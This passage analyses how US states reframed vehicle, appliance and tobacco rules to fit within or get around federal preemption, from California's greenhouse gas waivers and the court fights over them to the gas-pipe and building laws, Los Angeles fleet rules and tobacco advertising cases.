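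FindLaw's *49 U.S.C. § 32919* (2024) sets out only two exceptions to the Act's preemption of state rules. A state may require carmakers to disclose fuel economy if its rule is identical to the federal one, and it may set fuel economy requirements for vehicles it obtains for its own use. Neither exception lets California set a mileage standard for cars sold to the public.

California had already faced a challenge under this clause over its zero-emission vehicle programme, which began in 1990 and required large carmakers to sell a growing share of cars with no exhaust. In 2001 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution agency, let carmakers meet part of the requirement with hybrids, with some credits based on the hybrids' fuel efficiency. Carmakers and dealers sued, and in June 2002 a federal judge in Fresno temporarily blocked the new version because the fuel economy law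 probably preempted it. In response, the board rewrote the programme in 2003, removing the references to fuel economy and efficiency and basing the hybrid credits on features such as the power of the electric motor. Carmakers could still earn credits with much the same hybrids, so the change was clearly a relabelling.

### From AB 1493 to grams per mile

Governor Gray Davis signed AB 1493, the first American law to require limits on greenhouse gases from cars, in July 2002, about six weeks after the Fresno ruling. The law required the Air Resources Board to achieve the "maximum feasible and cost-effective reduction" of these gases from passenger vehicles, starting with the 2009 model year, but did not set a numerical limit. The legislature also ruled out politically risky methods by barring the board from taxing fuel or driving, banning sport utility vehicles, requiring lighter cars or lowering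 the speed limit.

The law did not mention a miles-per-gallon target. Its findings stated that global warming would impose "compelling and extraordinary impacts" on California, including a smaller snowpack, more air pollution on hot days, wildfires and damage to the coast. The phrase "compelling and extraordinary" comes from section 209(b), so California's legislators were evidently writing with the waiver in mind, though the dangers they listed were real.

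In 2004 the board turned the law into limits on grams of greenhouse gas per mile, averaged across each manufacturer's sales. It set one schedule for cars and the lightest trucks and another for heavier pickups and sport utility vehicles. The rule covered carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and hydrofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that leak from air conditioners. The board counted each of the other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

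### Converting grams into gallons

Burning a gallon of petrol emits about 8,887 grams of carbon dioxide. The figure is nearly constant because it depends on the carbon in the fuel, and a car has no practical way to filter carbon dioxide out of its exhaust. The conversion is therefore a division:

miles per gallon = 8,887 ÷ grams of carbon dioxide per mile

A car that emits 250 grams per mile travels 8,887 ÷ 250, or about 35.5 miles, on a gallon. The same sum converts California's limits, if carmakers met them entirely by burning less petrol:

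| Model year | Cars and lightest trucks | Equivalent | Heavier light trucks | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 323 g/mile | 27.5 mpg | 439 g/mile | 20.2 mpg |
| 2012 | 233 g/mile | 38.1 mpg | 361 g/mile | 24.6 mpg |
| 2016 | 205 g/mile | 43.4 mpg | 332 g/mile | 26.8 mpg |

The federal fuel economy standard for cars was 27.5 miles per gallon at the time, the same as the first figure in the table. The two kinds of regulation also share a measurement. The federal test determines a car's official fuel economy by capturing its exhaust, measuring the carbon and calculating how much fuel the engine burned.

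California's greenhouse gas limit differed from a fuel economy standard because manufacturers could meet part of it by reducing refrigerant leaks, which saves no fuel. The difference was small in the federal standards set in 2010. For the 2016 model year, the EPA set a greenhouse gas target of 250 grams per mile, equivalent to 35.5 miles per gallon, while the fuel economy target for the same cars was 34.1. A car at 34.1 miles per gallon emits about 261 grams per mile, so only about 4 per cent of the greenhouse gas limit lay outside the fuel economy standard. The agencies expected carmakers to close most of this 11-gram gap with better air conditioners.

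The difference is larger for other fuels. Diesel contains more carbon per gallon, so a diesel car needs about 40.7 miles per gallon to stay within 250 grams. A battery car meets any exhaust limit and uses no petrol. But in 2009 nearly every new car ran on petrol, so to comply, manufacturers mostly had to sell cars that used less of it. That gave the carmakers a strong case under the functional test that the Supreme Court applied to slaughterhouses.

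### What two district courts decided in 2007

Vermont adopted California's greenhouse gas standards in 2005, and carmakers and dealers sued that November. In *Green Mountain Chrysler Plymouth Dodge Jeep v. Crombie*, they argued that federal control of fuel economy left Vermont no authority to adopt the standards. Judge William Sessions heard the case over several weeks in April and May 2007 and upheld the standards on September 12 (Haughey, *Green Mountain Chrysler Plymouth Dodge Jeep v. Crombie*).

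Sessions held mainly that ordinary preemption did not apply. The fuel economy law requires the federal government to consider "other motor vehicle standards of the Government" when it sets mileage targets, and the original 1975 text included California standards with an EPA waiver among these federal standards. He concluded that a California standard with a waiver must be reconciled with the fuel economy programme as another federal standard would be. In case a higher court disagreed, he also held that the rule was not in effect a fuel economy standard, citing its coverage of other gases, its credits for air conditioning and its treatment of alternative fuels. He did not believe the carmakers' claims that the limits would be ruinously expensive or technically impossible.

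Judge Anthony Ishii reached the same result for California's own rule that December, in *Central Valley Chrysler-Jeep v. Goldstene*. He relied heavily on *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the April 2007 decision in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The federal government had argued that the EPA could not limit carbon dioxide from cars without intruding on fuel economy regulation. The justices replied that the EPA's duties and the fuel economy regulator's might overlap but that both agencies could carry them out. Ishii reasoned that if the EPA could regulate carbon dioxide despite the overlap, Congress could hardly have meant to stop California from doing so with the EPA's permission. He read "related to fuel economy standards" to cover only rules that were aimed at mileage or were equivalent to mileage rules in practice.

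Both judges were persuasive about what Congress wanted. It would have been odd for Congress to preserve California's emission standards so carefully in one law and then void many of them in another without saying so. Even the older smog controls affected mileage. Their argument is weaker on the text of the waiver. Section 209(b) directs the EPA to "waive application of this section", which means section 209, but the bar on state fuel economy rules is in a different statute. *Massachusetts v. EPA* doesn't quite resolve this problem either, since the fuel economy law preempts states and not the EPA.

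No appeals court has resolved the question. Carmakers agreed to drop their lawsuits as part of a national settlement in 2009, and the Climate Litigation Database's last entry for the Vermont case, *Green Mountain Chrysler Plymouth Dodge Jeep v. Crombie*, is a motion to dismiss in April 2010.

### A waiver that changed with the president

California still needed a waiver after winning in court. It had applied for one in December 2005. The EPA announced its refusal in December 2007, eight days after Ishii's ruling, and published its reasons the following March. The agency said Congress had created the waiver for local and regional pollution, such as the smog that collects in the Los Angeles basin. Greenhouse gases mix through the whole atmosphere, so a ton emitted in California does no more harm there than a ton emitted in China. The agency therefore concluded that California did not need "such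 State standards" to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions.

This was the only time the EPA had refused California a waiver in full. Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia notes this in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2026 decision on later waivers in which she recounts much of this history.

Under President Barack Obama, the EPA reversed itself and granted the waiver on July 8, 2009. It returned to its traditional reading, which requires California to show that it needs a separate vehicle programme as a whole. The state's smog easily met that test. The agency also found that the waiver's opponents had failed to disprove that climate change was a compelling and extraordinary problem for California. The evidence included damage to the state's water supply and coast, and the effect of a warmer climate on ozone, the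 main ingredient of smog.

If the EPA asks only whether California needs its own programme, the requirement will rarely block a standard, because the state's smog justifies every standard in the programme. But if the EPA examines each standard separately, it can refuse rules one at a time, although the Act tells California to judge its standards "in the aggregate". The words "such State standards" seem to refer to that aggregate, which favours the traditional reading, in which the EPA considers the programme as a whole.

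The 2009 decision also contains an argument that was awkward for California in court. According to Howell, the Air Resources Board had found that the greenhouse gas limits would improve health by cutting "upstream" pollution, the smog-forming pollution from producing and distributing petrol. Lower fuel consumption does reduce this pollution, but the state was claiming credit before the EPA for the fuel its rule would save, while in court it had to say that it was not regulating fuel economy.

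The settlement with carmakers made the dispute less urgent. The Obama administration issued national greenhouse gas standards for the 2012 to 2016 model years, and California agreed to accept cars that met them as complying with its own standards.

In 2013 the EPA granted a waiver for Advanced Clean Cars, which Howell describes as "a single coordinated package" covering smog, soot and greenhouse gases. The programme aimed to cut carbon dioxide from new light vehicles by 34 per cent between the 2016 and 2025 model years. A trade group for oil refiners objected that California's climate-change conditions were not extraordinary compared with those in the rest of the country.

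President Donald Trump's first administration adopted that argument. In September 2019 the EPA withdrew the waiver for California's greenhouse gas limits and zero-emission requirement. In the same document, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the fuel economy programme, also revived the fuel economy argument (EPA and NHTSA, 2019). It issued regulations declaring that its own statute preempted such state rules. NHTSA reasoned from the chemistry described above that a state that limits carbon dioxide from petrol cars is limiting their fuel use. If NHTSA was right, the rules would be preempted even with an EPA waiver.

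The next administration undid both steps. In *Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Preemption* (December 2021), NHTSA repealed its entire declaration without deciding whether the state rules were preempted. The EPA restored the waiver in March 2022. Fuel producers challenged the restored waiver, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* that they had standing to sue. The Court did not address the waiver's merits, but Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025) suggested that the ruling might allow more challenges.

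### Electric cars as smog control

California created the zero-emission requirement in 1990 to reduce smog. Los Angeles had some of the worst air in the country, and a car without an exhaust pipe could not add to it. As petrol engines became cleaner, climate change became the more important reason to replace them. The board kept justifying the requirement as a way to reduce smog, though that reason had become weaker.

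Requiring a manufacturer to sell electric cars doesn't lower the total smog-forming emissions its fleet is permitted, because California also limits the fleet's average. Suppose the limit is 30 milligrams per mile and a company sells ten cars. If one is electric and counts as zero, the other nine can average about 33 milligrams and the company still complies. The California Air Resources Board said much the same in its 2012 waiver request, explaining that the requirement gave no extra reduction in smog-forming exhaust because the average limit already determined how clean the fleet would be. The Trump administration later used this admission against the board.

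California had two better arguments. Electric cars reduce pollution from refineries and petrol stations, which the average limit does not cover. The state also expected to need far cleaner transport in later decades to meet federal air quality standards, and building a market for electric cars would take time. Howell cites a finding that California has seven of the ten worst areas in the country for ozone.

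In the next version, Advanced Clean Cars II, the board strengthened the smog rationale by changing what carmakers had to do. The rule required zero-emission vehicles to make up all new car sales by 2035, with a limited allowance for plug-in hybrids. It also gradually stopped manufacturers from counting electric cars towards their average for smog-forming pollutants, so that they could not use electric sales to offset dirtier petrol cars.

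### Congress uses a different route

In February 2025 the EPA sent three California waivers to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress cancel new federal regulations quickly. The Senate needs only a simple majority, instead of the 60 votes that most legislation requires. The waivers covered:

- Advanced Clean Cars II
- Advanced Clean Trucks, which required manufacturers to sell rising shares of zero-emission trucks
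- the Omnibus rule, which tightened limits on nitrogen oxides from trucks and heavy engines

The Congressional Review Act applies to "rules", and the EPA had always treated a waiver as an order, meaning a decision about one applicant. The federal government relabelled waivers as rules to use the Act's easier procedure. Congress's Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian both said the Act did not cover waivers, but the Senate majority bypassed their advice by adopting a new interpretation of its procedures. Congress passed all three resolutions, and Trump signed them on June 12, 2025.

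Cancellation under this law is also harder to reverse than an EPA withdrawal. The agency may not reissue a cancelled rule "in substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. A future EPA could not restore these waivers on its own, as it did the 2013 waiver. California could propose something different, but opponents could sue over whether it was different enough.

California and ten other states sued the same day. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, they argued that the reclassification was a pretext and that the resolutions violated the separation of powers and principles of federalism. On February 19, 2026, the trial court heard argument on the federal government's motion to dismiss, according to the timeline in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Vehicle Emissions Standards*. In July the appeals court ruled that three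 trade groups for carmakers and dealers were entitled to join the defence.

Meanwhile, the EPA targeted four more waivers by sending them to Congress on June 12, 2026: the 2009 greenhouse gas waiver, the 2013 Advanced Clean Cars waiver, the 2022 reinstatement of that waiver, and one for small engines such as those in lawn mowers. The agency said the waivers had "prospective, national effects" and that earlier administrations had wrongly withheld them from Congress (EPA, 2026). It added two waivers for ships and harbour craft in July.

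On September 2, 2026, Judge Howell blocked the EPA from reclassifying California's waivers as rules. The agency's lawyers had told her that it had only sent reports to Congress and had not reclassified anything, but the EPA had said in a press release that it had "determined that each of these waivers is a rule". She found that California was likely to win its case because the agency had identified no statute that let it turn an old order into a rule and had not explained its change of position. She ordered the EPA to restore the previous status of the four waivers as far as it could and to stop reclassifying others. *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that lawmakers had been preparing to vote that month.

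Senate Majority Leader John Thune and other Republicans asked an appeals court on November 4 to overturn the ruling, arguing that Howell had interfered with Congress's internal procedures despite an express statutory restriction. The Congressional Review Act does bar judicial review of actions under it, and Howell's view that the bar does not protect the EPA's reclassification may be the most vulnerable part of her decision. By November 4 the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote, according to *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026), and the challenge to the 2025 resolutions was still undecided. California had therefore lost the three waivers that Congress cancelled in 2025, at least for the time being, and kept the others.

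### What the waiver changed on the road

The waiver has influenced federal standards. Howell quotes an appeals court's finding that the first federal emission standards "were largely borrowed from California". In 1988 California began requiring onboard devices that detect faults in a car's emission controls, two years before Congress required them nationally.

By May 2025, seventeen other states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's vehicle standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). The Air Resources Board estimated that the states following California's standards accounted for 39.7 per cent of new light vehicle registrations and 25.4 per cent of new heavy vehicle registrations. These figures show how much of the market the rules cover, but not how much cleaner the rules have made vehicles.

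The effect on emissions is harder to establish. *Raising standards to lower diesel emissions* (Schwarzman and colleagues, 2021) compares official estimates, which show that diesel soot emissions fell by 78 per cent in California and 51 per cent in the rest of the country between 1990 and 2014. The comparison supports the view that California's policies worked, but it cannot isolate the waiver's effect, because the state also regulated fuel, ports and trucks already on the road.

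Higher emissions in other states may have offset some of the greenhouse gas reductions from California's limits. Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2012), in *Unintended consequences from nested state and federal regulations*, simulated the car market with the AB 1493 limits in force in fourteen states. Federal fuel economy standards apply to a manufacturer's national average, so a company that sold more efficient cars in California could sell less efficient ones in Texas and still comply. In the simulation, this and changes in the used car market cancelled well over half of the reduction from new cars in the states with the limits. These results are modelled rather than measured, and the national greenhouse gas standards soon removed most of the difference between the states. They still suggest that the overlap between greenhouse gas and fuel economy standards had practical as well as legal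 consequences.

The 2019 withdrawal of the waiver is an imperfect test of what carmakers would do without it, because Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen made agreements with California to keep reducing emissions. They did so partly because they had already invested in cleaner cars and expected demand for electric ones to grow. Like Vermont in its agreement with Entergy, California used contracts to secure commitments that it might not have been able to impose by law. The federal appeals court in Washington later cited such investments in cleaner cars when it doubted that ending the waiver would change what carmakers sold. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Diamond*, finding that fuel producers would likely recover at least some sales.

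### How much was relabelling?

California had no existing mileage standard to relabel as a greenhouse gas limit, although its limits required carmakers to do much the same things as a fuel economy standard would. The state's legislators said openly that they wanted to slow climate change. They did not need the kind of evasion recorded on Vermont's tapes, because section 209(b) does not require smog to be the only reason for a standard.

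Preemption explains little about why California set its limits in grams of carbon dioxide. The European Union faced no ban on fuel economy rules, and in 2009 it also set its limits for cars in grams, at 130 per kilometre. A government concerned about climate change would probably choose grams anyway, because they measure what it wants to reduce and let carmakers use any fuel or technology.

The waiver explains more about how California justified its climate and fuel policies than about why it adopted them. The state wrote the "compelling and extraordinary" findings in AB 1493 to fit the waiver, and it had good reason to emphasise ozone and refinery pollution when it applied to the EPA. The clearest relabelling was in the zero-emission programme, first in the hybrid credits of 2003 and later in the claim that an electric car requirement was needed to reduce smog, when the state's average limit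 already capped smog-forming exhaust. Even there, the climate and air-pollution goals partly overlapped, and they overlapped more under Advanced Clean Cars II.

California gave up little of its climate goal to fit the carve-out, but its rules came to depend on a waiver that each new administration could reconsider. Limiting the rules to traditional air pollutants would not have removed that risk. The Omnibus rule covered nitrogen oxides, the kind of pollution for which Congress created the waiver, and Congress cancelled it along with the electric vehicle rules. An Air Resources Board official told Howell's court that it was "not yet obvious" which regulations could replace the lost reductions.

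## What did states write where the emissions waiver did not reach?

Only California can obtain a waiver, and only for standards on new vehicles and engines. A waiver doesn't help a city that wants cleaner taxis, and it doesn't apply to boilers or kitchen stoves, which a different federal statute governs. Governments that could not set a standard have tried regulating purchases, leases, gas pipes and combustion instead. Courts have struck down some of these substitutes and upheld others that have much the same practical effect.

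### What Los Angeles fleets could buy

In 2000 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in the Los Angeles area, adopted six Fleet Rules for operators of 15 or more vehicles, such as street sweepers, buses, garbage trucks and airport shuttles. An operator adding or replacing a vehicle generally had to choose one that ran on natural gas, electricity or another alternative to diesel. For cars, it could also choose a model in one of California's lower-emission categories. All six rules covered public fleets, and three also covered private ones.

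The district applied these rules to buyers, not manufacturers. It argued that it had set no new emission "standard", since operators were only choosing among vehicles already certified for sale in California. Two lower courts agreed, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument by eight votes to one in *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2004). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a standard is a criterion a vehicle must meet, such as a limit on a pollutant, and that a government can enforce it against buyers as well as manufacturers. A manufacturer's right to sell a vehicle means little if nobody may buy it. The Los Angeles fleets were only part of the market, but if one district could write such rules, every other district could too.

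Justice David Souter, dissenting, would have allowed rules that applied only when a suitable vehicle was already on the market, because those rules would not force anyone to build one. Scalia replied that the government would still be creating demand and pushing manufacturers to meet it. He left open whether the Clean Air Act also bars voluntary incentives, and sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether any part of the rules survived.

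### Government as a customer

The rules for state and local governments' own fleets did survive. In *Engine Mfrs. Ass'n v. SCAQMD* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, relied on the market participant doctrine, which distinguishes a state that regulates a market from one that buys or sells in it. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in disputes over interstate trade. In 1980, for example, it let South Dakota, which sold cement, reserve its supply for local customers during a shortage. The Court later extended the doctrine to preemption, reasoning that federal law displaces a state's regulation but not its ordinary decisions as an owner or customer.

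A government can qualify by showing that it is acting on its own interest in obtaining goods or services it needs. The Ninth Circuit did not require it to seek the lowest price, since private companies also consider more than price. A city may therefore insist on low-emission garbage trucks, as a supermarket chain might insist on low-emission delivery vans.

The doctrine does not protect everything a government does with its money. In 1986 the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was using its purchases to punish them. In 2013 the Court ruled that the disputed terms in agreements the Port of Los Angeles required trucking companies to sign were regulation. The port called itself a business managing its property, but it had backed the agreements with criminal penalties on terminal operators that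 admitted trucks not covered by an agreement, which no ordinary landlord can do.

The 2007 ruling left the rules for private and federal fleets unsettled. The district had argued that most of the private fleets worked under government contracts, according to *Court Ruling Upholds Clean Vehicle Fleet Rules*, a press release from NRDC, an environmental group that had joined the case on the district's side. If so, the district might still be able to regulate a private garbage company through the company's contract with a city. It could not regulate a hotel's airport shuttle or a household's car purchase that way. California's own emission standards, by contrast, apply to new cars no matter who buys them.

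### New York's taxis

New York City began with an explicit mileage standard. In December 2007 its taxi commission required new cabs to get 25 miles per gallon in city driving from October 2008, and 30 a year later. Most cabs then got 12 to 14, according to *Testing the Scope of Fuel Economy Standard Preemption*, a law review article on the litigation. By the conversion in the previous section, going from 14 to 30 miles per gallon would cut a cab's carbon dioxide per mile by more than half. But Congress had barred state and local fuel economy rules, and a federal judge blocked this one within weeks of its start date.

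The city did not appeal. In March 2009 it repealed the rule, which had required cabs to meet a mileage figure. It then changed the lease caps, which limit what a fleet owner may charge a driver to use a cab. Drivers pay for their own petrol, so owners had little reason to buy efficient cars. The new caps gave owners a financial incentive based on the type of engine, letting them charge more for a hybrid and making them charge less for a conventional car.

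Neither change was enough. According to ELR's *Metropolitan Taxicab Bd. of Trade v. New York, City of* (2009), the trial judge found that the caps amounted to a "de facto mandate" because owners would lose so much money on conventional cabs. The Second Circuit affirmed in July 2010, treating the hybrid engine as a proxy for fuel economy because the city had offered no other plausible reason for favouring hybrids. The city asked the Supreme Court to review the case, with support from the consumer group Public Citizen (*City of New York v. Metropolitan Taxicab Board of Trade*), but the Court declined.

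Dallas had more success with a smaller incentive. It let taxis running on compressed natural gas go to the front of the queue at one of its airports, and another appeals court upheld it. *The Efficiency of Energy Efficiency* (2017), a law review article, presents the two taxi cases as opposite answers to much the same question. But the Dallas dispute concerned the Clean Air Act's bar on emission standards, not the broader bar on rules "related to" fuel economy. Dallas drivers could also ignore the incentive and still make a living, whereas New York owners faced a cut in revenue on every conventional cab.

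Even if New York had won, the caps would have applied to few vehicles. The city had about 13,000 yellow cabs, well under 1 per cent of the vehicles registered there, though a cab is driven many times as far as a private car.

### Berkeley's gas pipes

The 1975 law that created fuel economy standards also governs household appliances. Once a federal efficiency standard covers a product, states may not enforce a regulation "concerning the energy efficiency, energy use, or water use" of that product. Congress adopted this wording in 1987, after the Department of Energy had freely granted states waivers and manufacturers faced efficiency standards that differed from state to state.

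In 2019 Berkeley, California, became the first American city to prohibit gas pipes in new buildings. Its ordinance didn't mention stoves or water heaters, but gas models can't run without a pipe. A restaurant trade group sued, and in April 2023 a Ninth Circuit panel found the ordinance preempted, calling it a "more circuitous route to the same result" as an appliance ban (*CRA v. City of Berkeley*, 2023, Justia).

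In its amended opinion in *California Restaurant Association v. City of Berkeley* (2024), a Ninth Circuit panel reasoned that "energy use" includes the gas an appliance burns in someone's kitchen, so a rule concerns energy use if it cuts that amount to zero. Eight judges objected when the court declined to rehear the case. Judge Michelle Friedland argued for them that "energy use" is a technical term for a figure manufacturers measure in a laboratory, and that Berkeley's ordinance did not change that figure.

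Berkeley then repealed the ban, Courthouse News reports. Judge M. Miller Baker, a member of the panel, had suggested that federal law probably lets cities tax gas or stop extending gas service. In November 2024 Berkeley's voters rejected a tax on gas use in large buildings.

### Limits on nitrogen oxides

Burning gas also produces smog-forming nitrogen oxides. The South Coast district had limited these emissions from appliances for decades. In 1998, its Rule 1146.2 set a limit of 30 parts per million for most of the equipment it covered, and the district later lowered that to 20. In June 2024, the district lowered the limit to zero for large water heaters, small boilers and process heaters, which supply heat for industry. The new limit, which no gas appliance can meet with current technology, takes effect in stages from January 2026.

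The dates suggest that the district was not relabelling Berkeley's ban, although the two look alike. The district decided on zero-emission water heaters in a December 2022 plan, and the San Francisco Bay Area adopted similar limits in March 2023. Both acted while Berkeley's trial-court win still stood and the appeal was undecided. The district also had a strong reason of its own, because Los Angeles has the worst smog in the country. By 2038 the district must cut nitrogen oxides by 124 tons a day to meet a federal ozone standard, or risk heavy fees and the loss of highway funding.

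Appliance manufacturers, builders and restaurants sued. In July 2025, Judge Percy Anderson of the Central District of California upheld the rule in *Rinnai America Corp. v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2025) as a measure against pollution that did not concern energy use. A divided Ninth Circuit affirmed a year later in *Rinnai America Corp. v. SCAQMD* (2026). Judge Lucy Koh relied heavily on the Clean Air Act, which makes states responsible for meeting federal air quality standards. She noted that the EPA had approved limits on appliance emissions since at least 1986, and that nothing in the appliance law suggested Congress wanted to stop them.

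The manufacturers warned that Berkeley could now bring back its piping ban as an emission rule. Koh answered that cities, unlike air districts, have no duty under the Clean Air Act to meet air quality standards. She also noted that the manufacturers had conceded ordinary limits on nitrogen oxides and objected only to a limit of zero. That concession weakened their case, because a limit of 20 parts per million also bans some gas appliances.

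Judge Kenneth Lee, dissenting, thought the Berkeley decision settled the case. A rule that no gas water heater can satisfy stops people from using gas water heaters, just as a ban on gas piping does. On the functional test, his argument is stronger. He was less convincing when he suggested that California had countless other ways to reduce the pollution. One of his examples was stricter vehicle standards, but state law gives the district no authority over vehicle emissions, and Congress had cancelled California's latest standards a year earlier.

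Koh also upheld the rule because the plaintiffs had challenged all of it, and at least part of it was valid, since federal efficiency standards do not cover process heaters. A narrower lawsuit could avoid that problem. In August, the plaintiffs filed Rinnai America's *Plaintiffs–Appellants' Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026), asking the full court to reconsider.

The rule will cut nitrogen oxides by 5.6 tons a day, about half of what the region's cars emit, according to *Court Upholds Landmark Rule to Advance Zero-Emissions Water Heaters & Boilers*, a press release from Earthjustice, whose lawyers defended the rule. That is about 4.5 per cent of the 124 tons a day the district needs to cut. Koh wrote that the rule would eliminate nearly 10 per cent of emissions in the basin, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The 124 tons represent a 67 per cent cut, so emissions without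 further rules would be about 185 tons a day, and 5.6 tons is only 3 per cent of that. Koh may have divided by the 61 tons that would remain after the required cut, which gives about 9 per cent.

Unlike Berkeley's ordinance, the rule also applies when owners of existing buildings replace equipment, but it leaves out most home appliances. In June 2025 the district's board voted seven to five against a separate plan to phase in zero-emission furnaces and water heaters for homes. The California Air Resources Board has considered a statewide cap on gas appliances' share of sales. Rinnai America (2026) opposed the cap in a comment letter, arguing that federal law preempts a partial ban just as it does a complete one.

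### New York's building laws

Two days before the *Rinnai* decision, the Second Circuit upheld New York State and New York City laws that keep fossil fuels out of new buildings. The state had told its building code council to prohibit fossil-fuel equipment. In new residential buildings, the city banned burning any fuel whose carbon dioxide emissions reach 25 kilograms for every million British thermal units of energy. Natural gas emits about 53, so the limit rules it out without naming it.

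The city limits carbon dioxide per unit of energy. Those emissions depend only on the fuel, so the most efficient gas boiler on the market fails the limit by the same margin as the least efficient. California's rule set a limit in grams of carbon dioxide per mile, which an efficient car meets more easily, so carmakers could call it a mileage standard.

In the Second Circuit's *Ass'n of Contracting Plumbers v. City of New York* (2026), Judge Myrna Pérez adopted Friedland's reading of "energy use" as a laboratory measurement. New York's laws regulated the type of energy an appliance used, not the amount. Hybrid engines had been a proxy for fuel economy in the taxi case, but gas was not a proxy for high energy use, because some gas appliances are more efficient than electric ones. Pérez agreed that states cannot escape preemption by "shifting their regulatory focus", and said her decision did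 not depend on New York's reasons for passing the laws. Yet she distinguished the taxi case partly because New York had plausible reasons other than saving energy, so purpose did have some influence on the result.

The two appeals courts have therefore left governments with different options. In the West, an air district can set an emissions limit of zero, but a city probably cannot prohibit gas pipes. In New York, a city can openly keep gas out of new buildings, and Berkeley's ordinance would probably have survived there. K&L Gates' *Heat Check* (2026) reports that trial courts upheld similar laws in Montgomery County, Maryland, and the District of Columbia in 2026. Both disputes have reached appeals courts, according to Barclay Damon's *Petition for Rehearing Denied by Second Circuit* (2026).

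New York's opponents asked the Supreme Court on November 13, 2026, to resolve the disagreement, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on *Mulhern Gas Co. v. Mosley*. The city's law already applies to buildings under seven storeys and will cover taller ones from July 2027. The state agreed in 2025 to delay its law during the appeals, S&P Global reports. Neither law applies to gas boilers in existing buildings, so their effect on emissions will grow only as fast as developers put up new buildings.

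### After Congress cancelled the waivers

When Congress cancelled three of California's waivers in June 2025, the state and its air districts already had several ways to reduce vehicle pollution without setting standards for new vehicles. One is to regulate places that attract vehicles, such as warehouses, ports and highways, which the Clean Air Act calls "indirect sources" and lets states review. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit upheld a rule that made developers in California's San Joaquin Valley reduce the total emissions from their construction sites, partly because the rule regulated each site as a whole rather than individual machines.

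The South Coast district used the same authority in 2021 to regulate warehouses of at least 100,000 square feet. Operators must earn a number of points each year that depends on their truck traffic. They can buy or host cleaner trucks, install chargers or solar panels, or pay a fee. This choice helps distinguish the rule from the Fleet Rules, which told fleet operators what to buy. A federal trial judge upheld the warehouse rule in 2023. The choice also makes the reduction in truck emissions less certain, since an operator can comply without buying or hosting any cleaner trucks.

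The district had been preparing a similar rule for the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. In November 2025 it settled for an agreement in which the ports promised to plan charging and fuelling equipment for zero-emission vehicles. A California bill introduced that year, AB 914, proposed to give the Air Resources Board authority over indirect sources across the state.

States can also regulate vehicles already on the road. Section 209(d) of the Clean Air Act, a savings clause, preserves their power to control the "use, operation, or movement" of registered vehicles. California relies on this power to test the emissions of heavy trucks, including those from other states. Testing can find trucks with failed pollution controls, but it can't make a diesel truck cleaner than its original design allows.

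States can also still use public purchasing. On the day President Trump signed the resolutions, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to identify manufacturers that kept following California's standards and to consider this when buying vehicles. The market participant doctrine should protect the state if it simply prefers cleaner vehicles, but the policy starts to resemble Wisconsin's if the state refuses a manufacturer's clean vehicles because of what the company sells to other customers.

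The Air Resources Board had also required large private fleets, port trucking companies and public agencies to buy zero-emission trucks, under a 2023 regulation called Advanced Clean Fleets. It asked the EPA for a waiver covering the private fleets but withdrew the request in January 2025, a week before Trump took office. That September the board voted to repeal the requirements for private fleets and port trucks but kept those for state and local governments.

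## How did tobacco preemption steer states from health warnings to sales rules?

Congress has preempted state tobacco law twice. Under the cigarette labelling act, as amended in 1969, a state's power over advertising depends largely on its reason for acting. The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 instead preempts state rules mostly according to what they regulate, and its carve-out exempts rules on sales. States have had little success in controlling what smokers read about cigarettes, but they can decide which tobacco products shops may sell and to whom.

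### Advertising "based on smoking and health"

In January 1964 the U.S. Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Some states began considering their own warnings, but in 1965 Congress chose a single national label instead. The original clause, quoted in the official summary of *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992) on FindLaw, barred states from requiring any other "statement relating to smoking and health" on cigarette packets or in advertisements. The 1969 amendment widened only the restriction on advertisements. The restriction on packets remains a separate provision in the U.S. Code and, as worded, applies regardless of a state's reasons for requiring a statement.

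In *Cipollone*, the family of a woman who had died of lung cancer after four decades of smoking sued three cigarette companies. Justice John Paul Stevens, in the leading opinion, examined the legal duty behind each claim. Federal law preempted the claim that the companies should have put stronger warnings in their advertising after 1969, because that duty was based on smoking and health. The claim that the companies had lied could proceed because it relied on the general duty not to deceive, which applies to sellers of every product.

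In 1999 the Massachusetts attorney general banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. Tobacco advertisements inside shops in the same zones had to be at least five feet above the floor, out of a small child's line of sight. Massachusetts argued that the clause did not preempt these rules because they concerned young people's access to cigarettes, which they could not legally buy, and not health. It also argued that Congress had meant to preempt rules on the content of advertisements, not their location.

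In *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001), five U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected both arguments. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that concern about young people's exposure to cigarette advertising was "intertwined" with concern about smoking and health. This is hard to dispute, since a state has little reason to keep cigarette advertisements away from children other than the harm smoking would do them. The argument about location was stronger. Justice Stevens, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought Congress had wanted to spare companies fifty different sets of warnings, and a rule about where a billboard stands does not create that problem. Congress took a similar view in 2009, when it let states restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising.

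O'Connor also wrote that states could still limit the size and location of all billboards, including those for cigarettes, and punish shops that sold cigarettes to minors. The Court struck down Massachusetts's rules on cigarette advertisements but upheld its rules that made shops keep tobacco where customers could not reach it without a clerk's help.

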